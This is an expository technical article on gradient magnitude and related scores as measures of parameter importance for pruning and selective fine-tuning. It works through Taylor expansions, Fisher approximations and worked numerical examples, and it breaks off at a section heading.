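# Gradient magnitude as a measure of parameter importance in pruning and selective fine-tuning

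## What a gradient measures and how it became an importance score

Gradient magnitude is the absolute value of the derivative of a neural network's loss with respect to one of its parameters. Researchers use it, alone or combined with other quantities, as an importance score, a number for ranking parameters. Pruning uses these scores to delete low-scoring parameters and make a network smaller or faster. Selective fine-tuning uses them to choose which parameters to update when training an already trained network on a new task.

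### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Most parameters are weights, each of which multiplies a signal passing between two units of the network. Each training example pairs an input with a correct output, and a loss function measures, as a single number, how far the network's output is from the correct one. The training loss L is the average of this loss over the training examples.

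Language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, the usual measure of a pruned language model's quality, is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among ten tokens.

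The gradient g of a parameter w is the derivative ∂L/∂w. If g is 2, raising w by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. An algorithm called backpropagation computes this derivative for every parameter in one backward sweep through the network, which is why gradients are cheap and why they are lying around whenever anyone trains a model. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a little way against its gradient:

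w ← w − η·g

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice the gradient at each step comes from a mini-batch, a small random group of examples, and so it is noisy.

Most current training replaces this plain rule with an optimizer called Adam. For each parameter Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and the step becomes

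w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (a small correction for the first steps aside). The division cancels most of the gradient's size. A parameter whose gradient stays at 1 and another whose gradient stays at 0.001 both move by about η per step. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, count Adam and its variant AdamW as the most common optimizers in deep learning research, so in much of the field a large gradient does not mean a large step.

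### Removing a parameter and updating one

Deleting a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. He and Xiao (2023), in *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, distinguish unstructured pruning, which deletes single weights and needs special hardware or software to gain speed, from structured pruning, which deletes whole filters and leaves a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. Sparsity is the fraction of parameters that are zero. The mask shows which parameters are kept, usually as a list of ones and zeros with one entry per parameter.

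In selective fine-tuning the mask multiplies the gradient, not the weight. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, write the update as w ← w − η·g·M, with M equal to 1 for the chosen parameters and 0 for the others. A parameter with M = 0 keeps its pretrained value and goes on contributing to every prediction, and Xu and colleagues separate their method from pruning on exactly this ground. One practical motive is storage. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, point out that each fine-tuned copy of the language model BERT takes up around 500 megabytes; if only a few parameters differ from the original, it is enough to store those. They matched ordinary fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while updating 0.5% of the parameters of a 330-million-parameter BERT. (They use "mask sparsity"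 for the share of parameters that train, which runs opposite to the pruning convention.)

A ranking can therefore serve two different purposes. For pruning, the relevant quantity is the cost of removal: how much the loss rises when the parameter goes to zero. For fine-tuning, it is the benefit of updating: how much the loss can fall when the parameter is free to train. These can point in opposite directions. Take a network with two parameters and the loss

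L = (a − 3)² + (b − 0.5)²

and suppose that a is now 3 and b is now 0. The gradient of a is zero, since a already sits at its best value, and the gradient of b is −1. Training a gains nothing, while training b can lower the loss by 0.25. But setting a to zero raises the loss by 9, and setting b to zero costs nothing because b is there already. Gradient magnitude puts b above a, which is the right order for choosing what to train and the wrong order for choosing what to keep.

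Measuring directly how much the removal of each parameter harms a network takes one run over the data per parameter. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, call this exhaustive measurement the oracle. Finding the best set of parameters to remove together is even harder. The image network VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps (the output channels of its filters), so an exact search would have to evaluate 2 to the power 4,224 subsets. The benefit of updating a parameter has no equally simple direct measurement, because it depends on the length of training, the optimizer and which other parameters are also being trained. Importance scores are therefore used as proxies for both quantities. Most of them need calibration data, a small sample of text or images to run through the network.

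### The family of scores

Five scores recur in the literature.

- Weight magnitude, |w|, needs no data at all. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, rank it among the simplest and most effective ways to choose weights for deletion.
- Gradient magnitude, |g|, is the steepness of the loss at the parameter's current value. The value itself does not enter.
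- The weight-gradient product, |w·g|, multiplies that steepness by the distance from w to zero. It estimates how much the loss would change on deletion if the slope stayed constant all the way.
- The squared-gradient score is the average of g² over examples.
- Weight times input activation, |w|·‖x‖, multiplies a weight by the size of the signals that reach it.

The weight-gradient product is often presented as the gradient of a switch or gate. Suppose a switch c multiplies the weight, so that the network uses c·w, with c = 1 for "on" and c = 0 for "off". By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to c at c = 1 is w·g. A paper that scores connections by this derivative is therefore using the weight-gradient product, even if it refers only to gradients. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) warn against confusing this derivative with the ordinary gradient, because the first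 measures the effect of a proportional change in the weight and the second measures the effect of an additive change.

The squared-gradient score is also called the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information. Fisher information measures how much a model's predicted probabilities shift when its parameters change slightly. The exact form averages squared gradients over possible outputs, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The empirical form uses only the correct output recorded in the data, which takes less computation. Sung and colleagues tried both for choosing which parameters to train and found similar performance. Because both forms describe small parameter changes, they may not predict the effect of deleting a large weight. They also measure the size of the shift in predictions, which is not necessarily an improvement.

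*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which scores weights by weight times input activation, after the discovery that some internal signals in language models are far larger than the rest. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, gives the formula as |w_ij|·‖x_j‖₂, where w_ij connects input j to output i and ‖x_j‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over the calibration data. Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output. It uses no gradient, but its score is closely related to the weight-gradient product. In a layer that multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, the gradient of w_ij on a single input vector is x_j times an error signal shared by all the weights feeding output i. On that one input, |w·g| and |w·x| therefore rank those weights in the same order. Over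 many inputs the rankings can differ, because the weight-gradient product counts an input more heavily when the error signal is large, while Wanda counts all inputs alike.

### Three ways to average a gradient

The formulas above leave something out. A gradient exists for each example separately, and a score has to combine many of them into one number. Suppose that a parameter has gradient +1 on one example and −1 on another. The first example would gain from lowering the parameter and the second from raising it. The mean gradient is 0, and so is its absolute value. The mean of the absolute values is 1, and so is the mean of the squares. By the first measure the parameter does not matter; by the other two it matters a good deal. Two more parameters are enough to make all three measures disagree about the ranking:

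| Parameter | Gradients on two examples | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of absolute values | Mean of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | +1.6, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

The absolute value of the mean gives the order C, B, A. The mean of absolute values gives A, C, B, and the mean of squares, which favours rare large gradients, gives C, A, B.

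This matters most for a well-trained network. Training stops making progress roughly when the mean gradient reaches zero. Every parameter then resembles A, in that individual examples still produce nonzero gradients but these cancel in the mean. Molchanov and colleagues built their criterion on this fact. If the product of activation and gradient follows a bell curve over examples, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean of its absolute value is σ·√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. This measures how much the product varies across examples, which may well be informative about a parameter but is no longer the slope of the training loss.

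Code often mixes the methods without announcing it. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that popular software libraries add up the gradients in a mini-batch and then square the total, although the definition calls for squaring each example's gradient first. He traces the habit to the programming framework PyTorch, whose batch operations return only the combined gradient. Adam's running average v has the same structure. The consequences are smaller than the table might suggest, and a line of algebra explains why. Let μ be a parameter's mean gradient and q its mean squared gradient. For a batch of B independently drawn examples, the expected square of the batch mean is

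μ² + (q − μ²)/B

When μ is close to zero, this is roughly q/B, the squared-gradient score divided by a constant, so the ranking is the same. When μ is not close to zero and the batch is large, μ² dominates and the ranking follows the absolute value of the mean.

Experiments are consistent with this. Van de Ven used the scores to protect old skills while a network learned new image classes. Accuracy was 83.4% with squared gradients from batches of 128 and 83.3% with squared gradients from single examples, a gap well within the noise. It was 69.5% without any protection and 84.9% when the Fisher information was computed exactly. Li and colleagues replaced the per-example score with Adam's v, which the optimizer already computes, and got comparable results in all six settings they tried. Neither result guarantees that the choice between batch and single-example gradients is harmless early in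 training, when mean gradients are still large.

### From relevance scores to fine-tuning masks

The idea dates from the late 1980s. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it, and estimated this from the derivative of the error with respect to a gate on the unit. The estimates ranked units well but were poor measures of how much the error would change. In a test where one of four inputs was sufficient for the task, removing that input raised the error by 5.36. The estimate was only 0.46, though this was still far above the estimates for the other three. The method also had trouble with well-trained networks, where the gradient nearly vanishes. One network had a unit that handled fifteen of sixteen cases and another that handled a single exception. With the usual squared error, the exception unit scored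 slightly higher (0.033 against 0.029), because the output for the fifteen cases was already nearly perfect and they contributed almost no gradient. Scoring with the absolute error instead restored the expected order, with 1.49 for the unit that handled fifteen cases and 0.17 for the exception unit.

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla argued in *Optimal Brain Damage* that the gradient is zero once training has converged, so they scored weights by curvature instead. Second derivatives required a lot of computation in the larger networks that followed, and by the mid-2010s weight magnitude had become the standard criterion.

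Molchanov and colleagues returned to gradients in 2016, multiplying each feature map's activation by its gradient. They reported that, in their implementation, curvature scores took 30 times as long to compute. (The survey by Hoefler and colleagues describes this criterion as the absolute value of the gradient, omitting the activation.) Lee and colleagues then scored weights before training by the product of weight and gradient, using a single mini-batch of about a hundred images. In 2019, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues squared this product in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, averaging gradients within each mini-batch and scores across mini-batches. Lubana and Dick (2020) observed in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning* that researchers were by then using scores designed for trained networks on barely trained ones, with surprisingly little loss of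 accuracy but little justification.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues and Sung and colleagues brought the squared-gradient score into fine-tuning, using it to choose which parameters to train instead of which to prune. Both groups computed the score on data from the new task and trained the highest-scoring parameters. Neither derived this choice from the benefit of updating those parameters. Xu and colleagues assumed that more important parameters carry more Fisher information, and Sung and colleagues called their notion of importance heuristically motivated. Elastic weight consolidation, the method in van de Ven's experiments, computes the same kind of score on data from an old task and uses it to limit changes to the high-scoring weights.

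## What the mathematics says about removing a weight

To find out what deleting a weight does to the loss, hold all the other weights fixed and treat L as a function of w alone. At the current value this function has a slope, the gradient g, and a curvature h, the second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope changes as w moves. A Taylor series uses these derivatives to estimate the loss at a distance d from the current value:

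L(w + d) = L(w) + g·d + ½h·d² + higher terms

Deletion is the step d = −w, so the cost of removal is

ΔL = −g·w + ½h·w² + higher terms

The higher terms together equal −w³/6 times the third derivative of the loss at some unknown point between 0 and w. They are zero if the loss is exactly quadratic.

The term −g·w can have either sign. If g and w have the same sign, gradient descent is already shrinking the weight, and deleting it lowers the loss to first order. If their signs differ, training is making the weight larger in magnitude, and deletion raises the loss to first order. Lubana and Dick made the connection exact by showing that when gradient descent takes very small steps, w² changes at the rate −2w·g, so the weights with the smallest |w·g| are those whose squared magnitude is changing most slowly.

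Pruning methods usually take the absolute value of the estimated change in loss because they aim to keep the loss unchanged. As a result, a weight whose deletion would lower the loss scores as high as one whose deletion would raise it by the same amount. Even so, Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy with absolute differences than with signed ones.

### Two weights compared

Take two weights that do not interact, in a network whose loss is exactly quadratic. Weight A has w = 0.01, g = 2 and h = 1. Weight B has w = 1, g = 0.05 and h = 3. Their costs of removal are

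A: −2 × 0.01 + ½ × 1 × 0.01² = −0.02 + 0.00005 = −0.01995

B: −0.05 × 1 + ½ × 3 × 1² = −0.05 + 1.5 = 1.45

Deleting A lowers the loss by about 0.02, and deleting B raises it by 1.45. A's gradient magnitude is forty times B's, so a method that kept the weights with the largest gradients would keep A and delete B.

| Score | Part of the expansion it keeps | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | slope only | 2 | 0.05 |
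| Weight-gradient product | slope times distance to zero | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | curvature term | 0.00005 | 1.5 |
| True change in loss | everything | −0.01995 | 1.45 |

The weight-gradient product ranks A and B correctly, but only narrowly, and it is a very poor estimate of the effect of removing B. The first-order change in loss is −0.05, a slight improvement, but removing B actually raises the loss by a large amount. The correct ranking is also partly luck. If B's gradient were 0.01 instead of 0.05, removing B would still raise the loss by 1.49, but the product would rank B below A.

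When h is positive, the curvature term is larger than the slope term once |w| exceeds 2|g|/h. For A that threshold is 4, far above the weight's value of 0.01, so the slope term alone predicts the effect of deleting A almost perfectly. For B the threshold is about 0.033 and the weight is thirty times larger, so the curvature term dominates. First-order scores therefore work best on small weights with steep slopes and worst on large weights whose gradients are near zero after training.

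### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Gradient magnitude is the right first-order score when every weight moves by the same small amount. Deletion moves each weight by a different amount, equal to the weight's own value, so the first-order score becomes the weight times its gradient, which still ignores curvature. Molchanov and colleagues, who scored feature maps by activation times gradient, gave the omitted term as half the squared activation times the second derivative at some point between the current activation and zero. They dropped it mainly because of the computation required. They also expected it to be smaller in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

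Optimal Brain Damage makes the opposite choice, dropping the slope and keeping the curvature. When several weights go at once, the expansion becomes

ΔL = −Σ g_i·w_i + ½ Σ h_i·w_i² + Σ H_ij·w_i·w_j + higher terms

where the last sum runs over pairs of deleted weights. H_ij measures how much the gradient of weight i changes when weight j moves. The full table of these second derivatives is the Hessian, H, and the curvatures h_i lie on its diagonal. For the network of about 2,600 parameters that Le Cun and colleagues studied, the table had some 6.5 million entries. They cut the expansion down with three assumptions: training has reached a minimum, so the gradients are zero; the deleted weights do not interact; and the loss is nearly quadratic. Each weight is then left with the score ½h·w². A backward pass much like backpropagation computes all the diagonal curvatures for about the price of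 a gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues tested their method on a network that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of ½h·w² raised the training error far less than deleting them in order of magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The sum of the deleted weights' scores matched the actual rise in error until about 800 weights, or 30%, were gone. After that the error rose more than predicted, which they attributed to interactions among the deleted weights and to higher-order terms as larger weights were deleted. With retraining, the error on both training and test data stayed almost the same until 60% of the weights were gone.

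Guided by the scores, they removed an entire layer from an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. Even a perfect estimate of the change in loss would have been a poor guide to accuracy in that case.

In the early 1990s Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the interactions back. They called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon, and it answers a slightly different question: how much does the loss rise if weight q goes to zero and all the other weights may move to compensate? Formally, the method looks for the step d that minimizes ½dᵀ·H·d, on condition that the entry of d for weight q is −w_q. The resulting cost is

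w_q² / (2·[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for weight q. The same calculation gives the best adjustment of every other weight i, which is −w_q·[H⁻¹]_iq / [H⁻¹]_qq.

When the weights do not interact, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_q and the formula reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage. Even with interactions, the predicted increase in loss never exceeds ½h·w², because the method can always leave the other weights unchanged. Optimal Brain Surgeon still assumes that the network is at a minimum and that the loss is quadratic. It also needs the inverse Hessian, which would have a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so large networks require an approximation.

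### The mean gradient vanishes at a minimum

At a minimum of the training loss, gradient magnitude and the weight-gradient product, when computed from the mean gradient, are zero for every weight, so they cannot rank the weights. Removing different weights would still increase the loss by different amounts. For example, if weight B's gradient were zero, deleting it would still increase the loss by 1.5.

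One reply is that real networks are rarely at an exact minimum. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracks the size of the gradient over the whole training set during training. With well-performing optimizers, the gradient shrank for BERT and for an image classifier trained on the small dataset CIFAR-10. It hardly shrank for the language model GPT-2 and grew for a classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet, although the optimizers were still making steady progress in both cases. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from the related observation that weights often oscillate indefinitely under stochastic gradient descent.

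Sometimes the training loss has no proper minimum. Most training uses weight decay, which in its basic form adds a penalty of ½γ·w² to the loss for each weight w, where γ is a small constant. Many networks also contain groups of weights that can be scaled by a common factor without changing the predictions, typically because a later step normalizes the signals. Scaling such a group changes the penalty but not the loss on the data, so the total gradient cannot be zero unless every weight in the group is zero. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) states this as a formal proposition.

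Weight decay affects the scores even when training converges. At a minimum of loss plus penalty, g + γ·w = 0, so the gradient of the data loss, g, is not zero for any nonzero weight. The first-order score −g·w then equals γ·w², which is positive for every nonzero weight and ranks the weights exactly as their magnitude does. As such a network approaches convergence, the score's ranking approaches that of |w|, which takes less computation.

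Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, kept both terms and scored each weight by |−g·w + ½h·w²|. They argue that there is no reason to expect convergence when training uses early stopping or dropout (switching off random units during training), and that pruning in several rounds without retraining moves the network away from the minimum after the first round anyway. Many methods for pruning networks that many devices train jointly still assume the gradient is about zero and drop its term, according to *FedFit* (2026).

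Molchanov and colleagues built their criterion on the other reply, which is that only the mean gradient vanishes across examples, so squared or absolute gradients still rank the weights. This is better than having no ranking, but the expansion above contains no term for the spread of gradients across examples. Using that spread to estimate how much removing a weight changes the loss therefore requires a further argument, usually that squared gradients approximate curvature.

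### Deletion is a large step

Derivatives describe the loss close to the current weights. For small steps, the error of a first-order estimate shrinks with the square of the step size, and the error of a second-order estimate shrinks with the cube. Halving a small step therefore divides the first-order error by about four and the second-order error by about eight. Laurent and colleagues consider both estimates extremely likely to be wrong for large steps.

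First- and second-order estimates of how much the loss rises when a weight is removed can be far too low, as the loss L = e^(−w) shows. The logarithmic loss of a confident classifier behaves roughly like this, falling exponentially as the correct answer's score pulls ahead of the others. At w = 5, the loss is 0.0067, the gradient is −0.0067 and the curvature is 0.0067. The first-order estimate of the increase in loss is 0.034, and adding the curvature term brings it to 0.118. The true increase is 0.993, more than eight times higher. The gradient and curvature are both tiny here because the weight has already brought the loss close to zero, and neither measures how much the loss would rise without it.

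The usual remedy is to prune in many small rounds and recompute the scores each time, which reduces the actual damage in experiments. This shortens the combined step in each round, though each deleted weight still goes all the way to zero at once. Laurent and colleagues also tried adding ½λ·w² to every score, which makes large weights less likely to be removed. If λ is large, the scores rank weights by magnitude. Magnitude can therefore be seen as a rough measure of how far an estimate has to extrapolate, which may partly explain why it works so well as a criterion.

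### Weights interact

Suppose that two weights a and b multiply the same input and feed the same output, so that only their sum matters, and let the loss be

L = (a + b − 2)²

with a and b both equal to 1. The loss is zero and the network is at a minimum. Removing either weight raises the loss to 1, and Optimal Brain Damage predicts this exactly, since h = 2. Adding the two scores gives 2, but removing both weights costs 4. The missing 2 is the interaction term H_ab·a·b.

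Optimal Brain Surgeon gives both a and b a score near zero, because after deleting one it raises the other to 2, which returns the loss to zero. (The Hessian has no inverse here, so one first adds a tiny constant to its diagonal, as Hassibi and Stork did.) The scores are correct for one deletion, but once a is gone, removing b raises the loss by 4, so the method has to recompute its scores after every deletion.

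Changing the loss to (1 − min(1, a + b))² gives a harsher case, in which either weight is sufficient alone. Removing either a or b leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 1. All first and second derivatives at the starting point are zero, and even the oracle, which measures each removal directly, gives both weights a score of zero. A better formula for scoring single weights cannot help here, because the mistake is deleting many weights based on one ranking.

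It is less clear how large interactions are in practice. Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined. *Network Automatic Pruning* (2021), which uses a related matrix, cites the observation that off-diagonal entries are generally much smaller than diagonal ones. Both may be true, because deleting a thousand weights involves a thousand diagonal terms and nearly half a million pairs, so interactions that are individually small can still make up most of the total.

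Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights on XOR, a task in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Deleting the weight selected by Optimal Brain Surgeon left zero error without retraining, while the error from the other two deletions could not be brought back to zero by any amount of retraining with gradient descent. From other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes selected the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. On the three MONK's problems, a set of small logic benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of earlier networks with 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39. These results prove that ignoring interactions between weights can lead to deleting the wrong one, but the networks are too small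 to show much about how often this happens in networks with billions of weights.

### Rescaling and relative change

Weights have no natural unit. For example, a ReLU neuron might have one incoming weight of 0.5, with a gradient of 0.2, and one outgoing weight of 1, with a gradient of 0.1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, because the neuron's output becomes 10 times larger for positive inputs and stays zero for negative ones, and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase.

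| | Incoming, before | Outgoing, before | Incoming, after | Outgoing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Gradient magnitude ranks the incoming weight first before the change and the outgoing weight first after it. Weight magnitude also reverses its ranking. The weight-gradient product is 0.1 for both weights before and after the change. This tie is correct, because deleting either weight silences the neuron and has the same effect on the loss. The Optimal Brain Damage score also stays the same, because h falls by a factor of 100 when w² rises by a factor of 100. The squared-gradient score changes by a factor of 100 where gradient magnitude changes by a factor of 10.

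The network's behaviour has not changed, so any change in the ranking reflects an arbitrary choice in how the network was parameterized. The problem is worst when a method compares weights across layers with very different scales. In extreme cases, it can remove every weight in a layer, which is called layer collapse. However, a score that doesn't depend on the weights' units is not necessarily comparable across layers. Molchanov and colleagues found that the raw values of some criteria varied with depth, so they divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer.

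A theorem from 2026 explains why the weight-gradient product has this property. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, showed that w·g is the gradient of the loss with respect to log|w|. The proof is one application of the chain rule. Write u = log|w|, so that w is e^u with the sign of w attached. The derivative of w with respect to u is then w itself, and

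∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂w)·(∂w/∂u) = g·w

Adding a small amount to a logarithm multiplies the original number by a factor close to 1, so w·g measures sensitivity to relative change. If w grows by 1%, the loss changes by about 0.01·w·g. Rescaling does not matter because percentages have no units. Datta and colleagues extended this to all the weights together. Among small relative changes of a fixed overall size, the one that raises the loss most is proportional to the list of w·g values.

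They also offer this as an explanation of why deleting high-scoring weights damages language models so badly. That explanation does not follow from the theorems, which hold for small relative changes, with an error that grows as the square of the change. Deletion is a relative change of −100%, and in the coordinate u it is an infinite step, since log|w| goes to minus infinity as w goes to zero. In the earlier example, shrinking weight B by 1% changes the loss by −0.0005 + 0.00015 = −0.00035, a small improvement, while deleting it raises the loss by 1.45. The damage that Datta and colleagues measured when they masked such weights is separate evidence, which the theorems do not support.

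### Squared gradients as a stand-in for curvature

Curvature would repair much of what is wrong with first-order scores, but it takes more computation, and many pruning methods substitute the squared-gradient score, the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018) sets out the reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the answer recorded in the data. For the logarithmic loss,

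h = mean of g² − mean of (∂²p/∂w²)/p

If the recorded answers occur exactly as often as the model predicts, the second mean is zero. Weighting each possible answer by p cancels the division by p, leaving the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its second derivative is zero, and the curvature equals the mean squared gradient. *Network Automatic Pruning* defends the condition in the usual way, arguing that modern networks have enough capacity for a well-trained one to come close to the distribution of the data.

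Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the squared-gradient score approximates the curvature only if the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to determine them. Large capacity makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. A network that fits its training examples almost perfectly has gradients near zero on each of them, so the squared-gradient score is also near zero, while the curvature generally is not.

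The clearest case is a model trained on squared error, with a loss of ½r² per example, where r is the prediction minus the target. If f′ is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the weight, each example contributes r²·(f′)² to the empirical Fisher and (f′)² to the exact Fisher. As the fit improves, the exact Fisher approaches the true curvature while the empirical Fisher approaches zero. At a residual of 0.01, the empirical Fisher is too small by a factor of 10,000. Optimal Brain Surgeon avoids this problem because Hassibi and Stork built their Hessian from derivatives of the network's outputs, without the residual. According to Laurent and colleagues, Optimal Brain Damage in practice used the same kind of approximation, known as Gauss-Newton.

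A shrinking score can change the ranking of weights, because the contributions of different examples generally shrink by different factors. Suppose one weight serves 99 examples with residuals of 0.01 and another serves a single example with a residual of 1, with f′ equal to 1 in every case. The exact Fisher totals are 99 and 1, but the empirical totals are 0.0099 and 1, which reverses the order. This is also why Mozer and Smolensky's squared-error score ranked their exception unit first.

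A model's good performance does not show that the empirical Fisher is a safe approximation. Kunstner and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, by comparing data that met the model's assumptions with data that violated them. When the assumptions were violated, the empirical Fisher was very inaccurate even at the minimum, and their analysis shows that more data does not necessarily fix this. Yet those classifiers were right at least 85% of the time, compared with 73% when the assumptions held.

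Kunstner and colleagues point out that the score, which is the mean squared gradient, equals the variance of the gradient across examples plus the square of the mean gradient. At a minimum of the loss, the mean gradient is zero, so only the variance remains. They suggest that methods built on the score may work because they respond to noise in the gradient rather than because they capture curvature. In virtually all cases they prefer the exact Fisher, which they note can be estimated with the same amount of computation. The estimate uses the gradient for an answer drawn at random from the model's predictions instead of the gradient for the recorded answer.

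Their criticism removes the standard justification for the score, but it does not show that the score fails at pruning, because it concerned optimization and they tested it only on small regression and classification problems. Li and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and observe that the empirical version remains a popular measure of importance. *Less is MoE* (2026), which uses the empirical version to trim language models made up of many parallel sub-networks, makes the more modest claim that its results are equally evidence for first-order pruning. *FedFit* simply lists replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information among its assumptions.

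Even the exact Fisher leaves out a weight's distance from zero, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the weight. Replacing h with F in Optimal Brain Damage gives ½F·w², which includes that distance. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026) derived the same ranking differently in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*. They treat deletion as a finite move from w to zero and measure its length by how much the model's predictions change along the path. If F is constant along the path, the length is √F·|w|.

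They tested this on a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer, using the exact Fisher and no retraining. Each was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The results below give accuracy as a fraction of the unpruned network's accuracy, averaged over the whole range from no pruning to complete removal. A score of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy until the last weight was removed.

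| Network and data | Magnitude | Fisher alone | √F times magnitude, F computed once | √F times magnitude, F recomputed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Transformer, MNIST | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.865 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.751 | 0.791 |

The Fisher score alone did worse than plain magnitude in three of the four settings and tied in the fourth. After losing half of its weights, the transformer kept only 29% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-10 when pruned by the Fisher score alone, but more than 94% with every version of the combined score. The expansion predicts this pattern, since the effect of removing a weight depends on the product of sensitivity and distance.

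Berman and colleagues also followed F along the path of each weight from its current value to zero, which addresses the objection that deletion is a large step. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this took more than four and a half days of computing instead of 37 seconds, and the result was again 0.791. Recomputing F after each round of deletions had helped much more. In these networks, the largest of which had about 546,000 parameters, most of the avoidable error probably came from removing many weights together, and rather little from the size of the change to each weight.

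## What the mathematics says about choosing weights to train

Fine-tuning uses the same expansion of the loss as deletion, except that the optimizer now sets the steps and they are small. If each trained weight moves by d_i, the loss changes by about Σ g_i·d_i. Plain gradient descent sets d_i = −η·g_i, so the loss falls by about

η·Σ g_i²

where the sum runs over the weights that train. When only k weights may train, the k weights with the largest gradient magnitudes make this sum as large as possible. A weight's own value does not appear in it, so the main objection to gradient magnitude in pruning has no force here.

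The rescaling objection is also much weaker here. The tenfold rescaling of a neuron's weights in the earlier example left the network's function unchanged, but it changes how gradient descent trains the network. The outgoing weight's gradient rises from 0.1 to 1, which correctly reflects that training that weight now lowers the loss a hundred times as fast at the same learning rate.

In this argument, g is the gradient averaged over the examples used to compute the step. The argument therefore does not cover the squared-gradient score, which can be high even when a weight's gradients cancel across examples and the step does not change the weight.

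### Plain gradient descent, sign steps and Adam

Some optimizers move every trained weight by the same amount λ and take only the direction from the gradient. The first-order fall in the loss is then λ·Σ|g_i|, summed over the trained weights, so choosing the k weights with the largest gradient magnitudes again maximizes it. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) proves a slightly stronger result. Among all updates that move no weight by more than λ and whose movements add up to at most kλ, none gives a greater first-order fall than a sign step of size λ on those k weights.

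Adam lies somewhere between the two. Mrabah and colleagues show that its first step is a sign step, ignoring the tiny constant ε. After that, a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less than one with a steady gradient. The first-order decrease in loss then depends on how steady each gradient is as well as its size, so the weights with the k largest gradients are not always the best choice.

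The best mask is the same for plain gradient descent and sign steps, but the share of the fall in loss that it preserves can differ a great deal. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 and 99 others have gradients of 0.01. Training only the first weight keeps 99% of the fall under plain gradient descent, where each weight's contribution is proportional to g². Under sign steps it keeps about half, because contributions are proportional to |g| and the 99 small gradients add up to 0.99.

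Song, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* that 1% of the weights in one layer of the pretrained language model RoBERTa-Large held 99% of the gradient norm. When the same layer was trained from scratch, the gradient norm was spread much more evenly. They conclude that updating a small share of the weights can move the model in nearly the same direction as a full gradient step and still lower the loss sufficiently. This follows directly for plain gradient descent, but they use their method with Adam-type optimizers, where the other 99% of the weights may matter considerably more.

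### The best fall from one weight

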